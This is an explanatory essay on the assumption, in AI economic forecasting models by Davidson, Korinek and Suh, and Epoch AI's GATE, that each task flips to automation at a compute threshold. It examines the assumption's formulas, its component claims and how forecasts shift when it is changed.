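# The assumption that each task is automated once compute crosses a task-specific threshold

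## The assumption and where it came from

Several models that forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) divide human work into many tasks and assign each task a threshold of computing power. Only people can do a task until a developer trains an AI system with at least that much computing power. AI can then do the task, and in most of the models it starts doing so immediately. Economists and AI forecasters use this assumption to turn projections of computing power into projections of jobs, output and the pace of AI research.

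Suppose that checking insurance claims for errors needs 10³⁰ effective FLOP, a measure of the computation that goes into building an AI system. People check every claim until someone completes a training run of that size, after which AI checks them all. A run nine tenths as large would automate none of the checking. A run ten times larger would change nothing about the checking except perhaps its cost, though it might automate other tasks with higher thresholds.

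### Compute and tasks

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well, and training compute is the number of operations this takes. These numbers are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10³⁰ is one order of magnitude above 10²⁹. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

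Runtime compute is what the finished model uses each time it does a task. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it freely, but each claim it checks uses more runtime compute. Training and runtime compute can substitute for each other up to a point, because a model that generates many answers and picks the best can match a larger model that answers once. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, puts the ratio at one to two orders of magnitude of runtime compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, and limits the total substitution to a few orders of magnitude. At the higher ratio, a model trained with 10²⁹ effective FLOP could still check the insurance claims if it used a hundred times the usual runtime compute, so a threshold in training compute alone is a simplification.

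Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. It accounts for efficiency because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. In the studies that *GATE* draws on, the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 2020 as the base year. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, 10²⁹ physical operations count as 10³⁰ effective ones.

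"Task" is the least clearly defined of these terms. It means a unit of work within a job, but modellers divide jobs into very different units. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, treat each job as one task, though they acknowledge that a taxi driver also makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a workflow that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes much of a plumber's day. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use "atomistic" tasks that are far smaller than the entries in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. They split one entry, "teach theories of economics", into recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding students' questions, grading and more.

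How narrowly tasks are defined affects how plausible the assumption is. If claims checking consists of thirty small operations and AI can do twenty-five of them, then either twenty-five tasks have been automated or one task has been partly automated. Defining tasks narrowly makes it more plausible that each is automated all at once, but also makes this harder to check, because occupational data describe broader tasks.

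### Four claims in one

The assumption packs together four claims:

1. A task flips sharply. AI does none of it below the threshold and can do all of it above.
2. One compute scale orders all tasks, so that tasks with higher requirements always come later.
3. Other inputs, such as data, practice environments or physical access, do not hold a task back once the compute exists.
4. Use follows ability quickly.

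Each of the four claims could be true while the other three are false. For example, only claim 1 would hold in a version of the insurance office that has a second task, answering customers' letters. In this version, AI is useless at each task until a developer obtains the relevant past files, and then it masters the task overnight. Which task it masters first depends on which files a developer obtains first, and the insurer hesitates for ten years before using the result.

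Claim 2 alone holds if larger training runs always make AI good at checking figures before they make it good at writing letters, but the improvement is gradual, missing files delay both tasks, and staff are slow to use the help. Claim 3 alone holds if compute is the only requirement, but compute spent on learning to check figures does little for writing, so each task has its own compute scale. In this case, AI's share of the work also grows gradually on both tasks, and the insurer is again slow to adopt it. Claim 4 alone holds if an office installs every new tool within a month, but each tool does a fifth of the work, took years of data collection to build, and arrived in an order that no ranking by compute would have predicted.

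Evidence therefore has to be matched to the claim it tests. For example, if a hospital leaves a capable system unused for five years, that counts against claim 4 but has no bearing on claim 1.

Claim 1 implies that each task is automated abruptly, but it does not forecast sudden change across the economy. Davidson assumes that AI capabilities improve continuously as inputs grow. The total number of automated tasks can rise smoothly because the thresholds are spread over several orders of magnitude, so each small increase in compute automates a few more tasks.

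Not all the modellers believe these claims are literally true. Davidson lists the lack of data, training environments and a delay before deployment among the framework's limitations, and uses judgement to stretch the final estimates by roughly 30 percent to allow for such frictions. *GATE* also leaves out the availability and quality of data, and Epoch AI concedes that its single automation rule ignores differences between manual and cognitive tasks, or between routine and non-routine ones.

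### Two lines of descent

The assumption that a task switches from labour to machines all at once comes from economics. Nakamura and Zeira credit Champernowne, in 1961, with the first model in which output comes from many tasks, each of which can be done by labour or, once the machine for it has been invented, by that machine. Joseph Zeira built the idea into a theory of growth in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In its simplest form, as Aghion, Jones and Jones restate it, a unit of a task takes one unit of labour before automation and one unit of capital after. The model leaves out cases where a worker uses a better tool or a machine does only the easy part of a task.

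In Zeira's model, though, firms buy a machine only when its cost is low enough relative to the wage. The 1998 paper's first result was that only highly productive countries adopt inventions that save labour but require more capital. Automation then leads to more automation by raising wages. People in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so their pay rises and the next machine becomes worth buying. Nakamura and Zeira later assumed that firms adopt all new machines, and worked out that this requires new tasks for people to appear faster than machines take over old ones. Otherwise, wages are too low to justify buying the machines. Economists in this tradition had therefore distinguished between a machine existing and firms using it well before anyone connected the idea to AI training runs.

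The compute scale came from AI forecasting. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave most weight to an approach based on the human brain. Cotra assumed that such a system would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and from this inferred how many parameters the model would have and then how much training data it would need. The median requirement fell between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mostly on the "horizon length", roughly how long the system has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

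The range is wide, but it describes one requirement for one event. Cotra also expected systems needing less compute to matter earlier, and guessed that models trained on short horizons could take over, or make much more efficient, more than 5 percent of economically valuable labour. The worked example was customer service calls. This estimate includes both replacing people and helping them, a distinction that is lost when each task has a single threshold.

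Davidson extended Cotra's single compute requirement into a range of requirements for cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20 percent of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, at 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. The ratio between the two is the effective FLOP gap. It is four orders of magnitude here, but Davidson considers anything from about one to eight plausible. The estimate for all tasks is based on Cotra's work, while the estimate for 20 percent is based on looser comparisons, such as how much the language model GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 after a training run some 300 times larger. Davidson describes the evidence as weak.

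Korinek and Suh explicitly combined the two lines of work. They order tasks by computational complexity and let a frontier advance through them. Much as in Zeira's model, capital or labour can do any task below the frontier, and only labour can do the rest. Korinek and Suh measure the operations needed to carry out a task, which is runtime compute, whereas Davidson measures the operations needed to train a model that can do it. The two measures could rank tasks differently, since a model that took a lot of compute to train may need little to produce any one answer.

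In 2025, *GATE* presented the link between compute and task automation as the AI community's standard framework. It names Cotra as an inspiration, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured AI's growing abilities as a rising tide.

### Why modellers want it

It is hard to forecast directly when AI will be able to check insurance claims. Compute is easier to forecast, because modellers can extrapolate from records of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report describes compute as a concrete proxy for the harder question of when transformative AI will arrive.

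Given a task's threshold, the date of its automation depends on how fast effective compute grows. Measured relative to the software used for Grok 4, the invented task's threshold of 10³⁰ effective FLOP is 2,000 times the compute used to train that model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while later data from Epoch AI showed 10.7-fold growth. The claims desk's task would be automated in about six years at the slower rate and in a little over three at the faster one. Using the faster rate in Davidson's model also moves its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, from 2043 to 2030.

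The retrospective also argues that effective compute has been a good measure of AI progress since 2020, despite the bad guess about its growth. This supports the framework, since critics at the time doubted that any such measure would work. But claim 2 needs individual tasks to be automated in the order of their compute requirements, and evidence about overall progress does not test that.

With many thresholds, a model can also include the effect of partial automation on AI progress. If AI becomes useful only when it reaches Cotra's one requirement, it contributes nothing to AI research before then. When tasks are automated one by one, an AI that can do a fifth of the work in chip design and algorithm research speeds up both, which brings the next threshold closer. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe three such feedback loops: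 automation attracts investment, makes compute cheaper and improves algorithms. In the best-guess simulation, automation goes from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in about 5 years with AI's own contribution, compared with about 12 years without it.

Those loops run only if laboratories and chip makers use the AI they have. Davidson expects them to do so with little delay because their work isn't customer-facing, so regulation and public distrust should slow adoption less than in medicine, for example. This version of claim 4 is narrower and easier to defend than one covering the whole economy.

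### What AI could do and what it does

Davidson distinguishes between AI being able to do a task and AI being used to do it. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes it requires, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. It can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough runtime compute for copies of the AI to replace everyone now doing it. Both conditions can hold before any firm has started to automate the task. Davidson therefore separates how fast capabilities grow from how fast their impact grows, and warns that the simulated rates of economic growth are probably too high because the model has no deployment lag. Korinek and Suh add that the gap between ability and use might never close for some jobs, because a society may decide to keep priests, judges and lawmakers human whatever machines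 can do.

In practice, it is hard to separate what AI can do from how much firms use it. To fix AI's starting point in 2023, Davidson took estimates of the AI market, between $10 billion and $100 billion, as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The simulations then redrew any set of inputs which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy, or more than 5 percent of research and development. But market size measures how much AI is used, so if firms in 2023 were slow to adopt it, the market could have been small even if AI could do more, and the filter would have thrown out cases it should have kept. The filter also lowered the median effective FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, so a belief about how fast firms adopt AI affected an estimate that is supposed to describe only what AI can do.

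## How three economic models turn compute into automated tasks

An automation function gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Korinek and Suh's model and *GATE* each use one to turn a forecast of computing power into a forecast of automation.

In all three models, the share of tasks AI can do rises gradually with compute, even though each task becomes fully automatable at a single threshold. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, with thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ effective FLOP. A training run of 10³³ effective FLOP passes half of the thresholds, so AI can do 50 tasks completely and the other 50 not at all. A run about 15 percent larger adds one more task, raising AI's share by one percentage point. If there are infinitely many tiny tasks, as both *GATE* and Korinek and Suh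 assume, the share rises smoothly.

The same curve would fit an economy in which no task ever flips. At 10³³ FLOP, AI might do half of the work in each of the 100 tasks, which is again 50 percent of all work. People would be left with half of every task instead of 50 whole tasks. A slightly larger run would raise AI's share of each task slightly. A smooth rise in AI's overall share of work is therefore no evidence for or against claim 1, that each task flips sharply. Testing that claim requires looking at individual tasks.

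### The Full Takeoff Model

At each step of simulated time, the Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the efficiency of AI software, the operations a dollar buys and the dollars spent. The automation function converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. AI then does those tasks in producing goods and services, in hardware research and in software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, gives each of these three activities its own production function, a formula that calculates output from capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The output pays for more chips and more research, which determine how large the next training run can be.

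To find the automated share, the model needs a threshold for every task. It derives them all from two inputs. T is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. G is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between T and the compute needed for 20 percent of those tasks. The model's code takes the seventh root of G:

u = G^(1/7)

The requirement for 20 percent of tasks is T/u^7, because dividing by u seven times is the same as dividing by G. The code sets the requirement at T/u^4 for 50 percent of tasks, T/u^8.5 for 10 percent and T/u^9.5 for 5 percent. Automation begins with the first task at T/u^10.5.

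In Davidson's best-guess case, T is 10³⁶ and G is 10⁴, so u is 10^(4/7), and each rung changes compute by a factor of about 3.7. Four rungs span 16/7, or about 2.3, orders of magnitude, so half of all tasks are automated once compute reaches about 10^(36 − 2.3), or 10^33.7.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Formula | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | T | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | T / u⁴ | 10³³·⁷ |
| 20% | T / u⁷ | 10³² |
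| 10% | T / u⁸·⁵ | 10³¹·¹ |
| 5% | T / u⁹·⁵ | 10³⁰·⁶ |
| 0% (the first task) | T / u¹⁰·⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The curve gets steeper as it rises. A tenfold increase in compute automates about 10 percent of all tasks over the first fifth of the curve, and about 22 percent over the last half. The thresholds span six orders of magnitude, compared with four for the gap, which excludes the first fifth of tasks. Because T and G determine every threshold, changing either one also moves the low thresholds, even if there is no reason to move them.

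The low thresholds cover few tasks but have an outsized influence. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, after which spending on chips and research grows faster. In the best-guess case, AI reaches that point a little above 10³⁰·⁶ effective FLOP. The model also sets slightly lower requirements for tasks in hardware and software research than for tasks in the wider economy. In Davidson's illustration, AI might already have automated 40 percent of the research tasks by the time it can automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks.

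The top of the ladder represents all cognitive tasks. It excludes a fixed fraction of tasks that are done by machines and equipment, and that neither people nor AI can do, however large the training run. In software research, the physical compute used to run experiments plays the role of this equipment.

### What "readily" adds to a threshold

Each of these thresholds differs from the level of compute at which an AI first manages a task in a demonstration. "Readily" also requires that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year.

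In an invented example, a model trained with 10³¹ effective FLOP can produce correct bills for a hospital, but only after the hospital has spent three years rebuilding its records system. Billing has not reached its threshold at that level of compute. A model trained with 10³² effective FLOP can use the old records, and the hospital could have it working in eight months. The threshold therefore lies between the two training runs, even though the smaller model could already write the bills.

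The threshold therefore includes some of the difficulty of adopting AI, and a test of AI ability alone can't locate the threshold. The definition also affects how far apart the thresholds are. If firms find it hard to divide a job between people and AI, an AI that fits easily into part of the job may need to be almost good enough to do all of it. Davidson takes this as a reason to put the requirement for automating 20 percent of tasks closer to the requirement for automating all of them.

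The year in the definition limits how long the changes would need to take, and adds no delay to the simulation.

### Enough copies to replace everyone

Davidson's other condition for automating a task, enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it, rarely delays automation in the simulations. A rough calculation shows why. A training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, needs hardware that performs 10²⁹ effective FLOP per second. Davidson's best guess is that one copy of an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10¹⁶ effective FLOP per second. Once training ends, the same hardware could therefore run 10¹³ (ten trillion) copies, which is also Davidson's figure. *GATE* puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion people, so there would be nearly 2,800 copies per worker.

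That surplus depends on how much compute it takes to run a copy compared with training it. If each copy needed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the hardware could run only a billion copies, too few to replace everyone. Runtime compute would then determine when the last tasks were automated, and the training compute threshold would matter less.

In the model, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks, without retraining or looking for work. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the number of people on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x), which is 2 when AI has taken over half of the tasks and 4 when it has taken over three quarters. Davidson considers the assumption of immediate reassignment more important where AI takes over whole jobs, because people who lose only part of a job can carry on with the rest of it.

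### The automation index

Korinek and Suh describe the switch from labour to machines with an equation for a single task. They give each task a complexity i, which in their preferred interpretation is the number of operations a machine needs to carry it out. The amount of the task that gets done is

y(i) = aₖ(i) × k(i) + aₗ(i) × ℓ(i)

Here k(i) is the capital that firms assign to the task, meaning machines of any kind including computers, and ℓ(i) is the labour they assign to it. The coefficients aₖ(i) and aₗ(i) are the productivity of capital and labour in that task. Labour's productivity is always 1. Capital's productivity depends on the automation index I, the level of complexity that technology has reached:

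aₖ(i) = 1 if i < I

aₖ(i) = 0 if i ≥ I

If a task's complexity is at or above the index, machines produce nothing on it, however many a firm assigns. Below the index, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour, and firms can mix the two in any proportion. This is the simplest form of claim 1, because a machine is never 60 percent as good as a person at a task and never makes the person faster.

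The equation describes which tasks machines can do, and prices determine which of those tasks they are used for. Firms pay a wage for labour and a rental price for capital, and choose the most profitable mix. While labour is scarce, the wage is higher than the rental price, so machines do every task they can. If automation outpaces the supply of capital by enough, the wage falls until it equals the rental price. Firms then have no reason to prefer machines, and people do some of the tasks that machines could do, even though this model has the simplest threshold of the three for what machines can do.

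Φ(i) is the share of tasks whose complexity is no greater than i. Tasks up to the index I are automated, so the automated share is Φ(I). Korinek and Suh assume the index grows exponentially at a rate set outside the model. In their baseline, automating more tasks does not speed up the index's growth, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model, automation speeds up the growth of compute.

Korinek and Suh compare the growth of the index to Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance roughly every two years, and to the compute used to train leading AI systems, which doubled about every six months. Moore's law is directly relevant to the cost of running a task. Growth in training compute is relevant to the index only if models trained with more compute can also carry out tasks that take more compute to run, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

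Tasks rank differently on this scale than they do by how difficult people find them. A simple computer can add two numbers in one operation, while Korinek and Suh suggest that a brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

### Whether the hardest task exists

Φ can have any shape, and its shape determines whether all tasks are eventually automated. If task complexity is bounded, Φ(I) reaches 1 when the index passes the most complex task. Korinek and Suh argue for a bound on the grounds that the brain has finite computing power. If complexity is unbounded, some tasks always lie beyond the index, so the automated share approaches 1 but never reaches it.

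Their "business-as-usual" scenario uses an unbounded Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail. If complexity is measured so that the simplest task has a value of 1, the share of tasks left to people is

1 − Φ(I) = I^(−λ)

where λ determines how quickly the tail thins out. With λ at 0.3, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, every tenfold rise in the index automates half of the tasks that remain. Since the index grows exponentially, each tenfold rise takes the same amount of time, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

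If task complexity is bounded, with tasks spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, each tenfold rise in the index automates a sixth of all tasks.

| Tenfold rises in the index | Automated share, unbounded example | Automated share, bounded example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% |
| 6 | 98% | 100% |

The economy that never reaches full automation has more of its tasks automated in every row except the last. Rapid automation of easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that full automation is near, or even possible, because that depends on how much compute the hardest tasks require. Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixed case in which AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as many cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder ones remains.

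The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* each specify an amount of compute that is enough to automate every task they cover. *GATE* has an optional setting in which investors suspect that the curve relating compute to the share of tasks automated might flatten out below 100 percent. The true curve in the simulation still reaches 100 percent, and the investors' doubts only affect how much they spend along the way to full automation.

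All three models also use a fixed list of tasks. Korinek and Suh defend this by saying that new occupations recombine old operations. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of defining a goal, writing, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before chatbots. The defence works only for their very small "atomistic" tasks, because new tasks keep appearing when work is divided into larger units, such as the entries in an occupational database.

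### The log-linear curve

*GATE* numbers tasks from 0 to 1 in order of complexity, and its automation function is close to a straight line. The share of tasks that AI can do with effective compute C is

f(C) = f₀ if C ≤ S

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log S) / (log T − log S) if S < C ≤ T

f(C) = 1 if C > T

f₀ is the share of tasks already automated when the simulation starts. S is the compute at which further automation begins, and T is the compute needed to automate all tasks. *GATE* calculates S by dividing T by 10^Δ, where Δ is its version of the effective FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude. The fraction in the middle line measures how far C has moved from S to T on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute counts as the same distance.

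By default, f₀ is 0.1, T is 10³⁶·⁵, and the gap between S and T is about six orders of magnitude, so S is roughly 10³⁰·⁵. If C is 10³³·⁵ effective FLOP, it is halfway between S and T on a log scale, and AI can do 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent, of tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute between S and T adds another 15 percent of all tasks.

The gaps in *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model are not directly comparable, because Davidson measures from 20 percent of tasks and *GATE* measures from the first newly automated task. The default thresholds in both models span about six orders of magnitude from the first task to the last.

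The starting points also measure different things. *GATE* takes its 10 percent partly from the growth of spending on computers as a share of the world economy, and partly from an estimate by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo of how much the task content of production changed between 1987 and 2017. That figure therefore includes decades of automation by ordinary software. Davidson's estimate of less than 1 percent in 2023 counts only what AI could readily automate.

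Beneath the curve, each task has a switch much like the one in Korinek and Suh's model. The amount of task i that gets done is

Lᵢ + Nᵢ if i ≤ f(C)

Lᵢ if i > f(C)

where Lᵢ is the number of people working on the task and Nᵢ is the number of "digital workers". A digital worker is a unit of AI labour that does as much of the task as one person. Once the curve has reached a task, digital workers can replace people one for one. Before then, they contribute nothing.

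In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize consumption over time. The planner can automate tasks sooner by putting more compute into training, but can't change their order. Even if automating tax advice were worth ten times as much as automating the task just before it on the scale, the planner would have to automate the less valuable task first. Epoch AI built the model so that incentives can't change this order, which is a strict version of claim 2.

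By default, people move freely to the remaining tasks, as in the Full Takeoff Model. The only other setting users can choose is the opposite extreme, in which people can do just the task they started with and leave the labour force when AI automates it.

### Paying for a smaller training run with more runtime compute

The C in *GATE*'s automation function is usually larger than any training run. It includes a bonus for letting the model use more compute on each piece of work:

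C = Cₜ × ι^(1/m)

Cₜ is the effective compute of the largest training run. The multiplier ι is the runtime compute used on a task divided by the least the task could need, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of runtime compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. By default, m is 2 and ι can go up to 10⁵. Because m is 2, the largest gain from runtime compute is the square root of 10⁵, or about 316, so a trained model can automate tasks with thresholds up to about 316 times the effective compute of its own training run.

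Doing those tasks is expensive. The runtime compute that one digital worker needs for a year of work on task i is

Rᵢ = max(1, F(i) / Cₜ)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i)

F(i) is the compute threshold for task i, given by the inverse of the automation function, which maps a share of tasks to an amount of compute. If the training run is at least as large as the threshold, the ratio F(i)/Cₜ is at most 1 and there is no penalty. If the run is smaller, the penalty is the shortfall raised to the power m.

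The other factor is the minimum compute the task requires, which rises with complexity. With the default values of 15 for γ₀ and 9 for γ₁, this minimum ranges from 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the simplest task to 10²⁴ for the most complex. The low figure is based on software that reads printed characters, and the high figure on the human brain. Davidson's 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for an AI that can do every cognitive task comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year, close to the high figure.

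The task at position 0.55 has a threshold of 10³³·⁵. Each digital worker doing this task needs at least about 10²⁰ effective FLOP a year. Suppose the planner gives the task 10²⁶ effective FLOP of runtime compute a year, which is 1 percent of what *GATE* assumes the world had available at the start of 2025.

| Largest training run (effective FLOP) | Penalty | Yearly compute per digital worker | Digital workers |
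|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³·⁵ or more | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 |
| 10³²·⁵ | 100 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 10³¹·⁵ | 10,000 | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10³¹ | 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Less than 10³¹ | AI can't do the task | – | 0 |

There is still a sharp cutoff, but it has moved down from 10³³·⁵ to 10³¹, and crossing it has little effect because ten digital workers would make almost no difference in a large occupation. From there, each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed to do the work by a factor of a hundred, until the training run reaches the task's original threshold. In *GATE*, AI therefore becomes able to do a task suddenly, but the amount of the task it does can grow over several orders of magnitude of training compute.

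This threshold is softer, but a digital worker still completes the whole task to the same standard as a person, even at a hundred times the normal cost. The model therefore leaves out augmentation, in which AI does part of a task and a person remains responsible for it. For example, it still doesn't include an AI that handles two thirds of the claims and passes the rest to a colleague.

*GATE* also uses the same m for every task, which is hard to believe. Much of the evidence for the trade comes from tasks where someone can tell good answers from bad ones. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. The same method would help less with a condolence letter if nobody could tell which of the 100 drafts was best.

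Davidson applies the same trade to the whole workforce. Suppose a developer completes a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP, a hundred times too small for an AI that can do every task, and has enough runtime compute for 100 billion copies of such an AI. Using that compute to run the weaker model might produce as much as one billion copies of the stronger one would. This loses 99 percent of the potential output, but what remains could still be plenty. Davidson thinks the trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. *GATE*'s default limit of 2.5 is within that range.

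As a result, a threshold depends not only on the task but also on how much spare runtime compute the world has and how much the task is worth to whoever pays for that compute. A later technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) bases the threshold on cost instead. Automating a task becomes worthwhile when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and the model tracks when each task reaches that point. This is close to Zeira's original condition for buying a machine.

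### Where each model builds in the four claims

The models differ least on claim 3, that nothing except compute holds a task back. Epoch AI's guide to *GATE* describes the results as forecasts conditional on AI improving only through more physical computation and better algorithms. The delays in *GATE* affect the supply of compute, because adding chips costs more the faster the planner expands the stock. The model includes no comparable cost for an office that has to rearrange its work to use the AI. The Full Takeoff Model includes some of that cost in its thresholds, because their definition uses the word "readily".

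| Claim | Davidson | Korinek and Suh | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A task flips sharply | Yes, though extra runtime compute can lower the threshold | Yes: capital's productivity goes from 0 to 1 | Yes for ability; the cost of using AI falls gradually |
| 2. One compute scale orders all tasks | Yes, by training compute, with lower requirements for AI research tasks | Yes, by the compute needed to carry out the task | Yes, by training compute; incentives change the timing but not the order |
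| 3. Other inputs do not hold tasks back | Yes for cognitive tasks; a fixed share of other tasks always needs machines and equipment | Yes in the baseline, where only the index matters | Yes, for physical and cognitive tasks alike |
| 4. Use follows ability quickly | Immediately, but a task counts only if firms could adapt within a year | Immediately, wherever capital is cheaper than labour | Immediately, wherever the planner finds the runtime compute worth its cost |

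## What happens to the forecasts when the assumption is changed

In the Full Takeoff Model, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. Suppose a forecaster decides that AI needs 10³⁹ effective FLOP to do every cognitive task, rather than Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶, but has learned nothing new about the first 20 percent of tasks. To keep the requirement for that 20 percent at 10³², the forecaster has to raise the effective FLOP gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The model then reaches 6 percent automation, the point at which investment in AI speeds up, about 2.5 years sooner.

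### Harder final tasks, easier first ones

The seventh root of the gap, u, sets the spacing between all the thresholds. Raising the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ raises u from about 3.7 to 10. The 20 and 5 percent levels are 2.5 steps apart, so the distance between them grows from 1.4 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Because the 20 percent level is fixed, the 5 percent level has to drop.

The same goes for every threshold in the first fifth. If E is the requirement for 20 percent of tasks and G is the gap, a threshold k rungs below the top equals

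E × G^(1 − k/7)

When k is greater than 7 the exponent is negative, so the threshold falls as the gap widens.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Best guess | Harder final tasks, original curve | Harder final tasks, alternative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁶·⁷ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ | 10³¹·¹ |
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ | 10³⁰·⁶ |
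| 0% (the first task) | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸·⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The 6 percent threshold, interpolated between the 5 and 10 percent rows, drops from about 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹. In the original version of the model, effective compute grew roughly 2.5-fold a year, so at that rate it would reach the lower threshold about 2.5 years sooner.

The wake-up can come sooner even when a forecaster raises the compute requirements for automating all tasks and for automating the first fifth. For example, raising the first requirement from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the second from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ cuts the compute needed to automate 6 percent of tasks to about a third of its old value.

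A critic who traced this behaviour to the code wrote the alternative curve in the last column. It ties the low thresholds to the 20 percent level alone:

- 50 percent of tasks: 0.00508 × T + 0.99492 × T/G
- 10 percent: 0.139 × T/G
- 5 percent: 0.037 × T/G
- the first task: 0.01 × T/G

These multipliers reproduce the original thresholds at the best-guess settings, so the two curves differ only when someone changes T or G. With harder final tasks, the alternative curve does not change the wake-up date, but going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 11 years, compared with 8.6 years in the original code.

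The curves also give different forecasts for a breakthrough. Suppose automating the first fifth of tasks takes 10³² effective FLOP, and an algorithmic advance then makes it possible to automate the rest with almost no extra compute. G is about 1, so u is 1, and the original code puts every task at 10³². Investors wake up three years later than in the best-guess case because no task can be automated early. On the alternative curve, they wake up at the same time as in the best-guess case. Full automation then arrives 3.4 years sooner than in the best-guess case, compared with a little over one year sooner on the original curve.

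One argument for the original curve is that if tasks bunch together above the 20 percent level, they may well bunch together below it. But its shape was partly a matter of convenience. The model's author expected the range from 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as wide as the range from 20 to 100 percent, and the code makes it about half as wide. Both curves keep all four claims and differ only in where they place the thresholds, which is enough to shift the forecasts by years.

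### Delays, missing data and displaced workers

Davidson also considers what would happen if claims 3 and 4 failed. A delay before laboratories use AI would postpone full automation and lengthen "takeoff", Davidson's term for the time between when AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and when it can readily automate 100 percent. However, if organisations take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, the early effects are delayed more than the later ones, and takeoff looks shorter.

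Data and practice environments could also make takeoff slower if they take a long time to build up, or faster if they don't. Slower seems more likely, because high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years, as some of the inputs to compute are. Dropping the assumption that displaced workers are reassigned instantly has a clearer effect. If people need time to move, fewer of them are improving AI than the model assumes, and everything it forecasts comes later.

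The simulations included none of this. Davidson adjusted their results afterwards, lengthening takeoff by 30 percent and adding roughly 10 percentage points to the chance that it lasts less than a year, mostly to allow for a jump in AI capabilities. The table compares the adjusted figures with the results of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

| Percentile | Whole economy, simulated (years) | Whole economy, adjusted | AI research and hardware, simulated | AI research and hardware, adjusted |
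|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

For the whole economy, the two adjustments almost cancel at the median, but the slow tail of the distribution gets much longer. The three-year median alone therefore doesn't show most of the effect Davidson thinks the frictions have.

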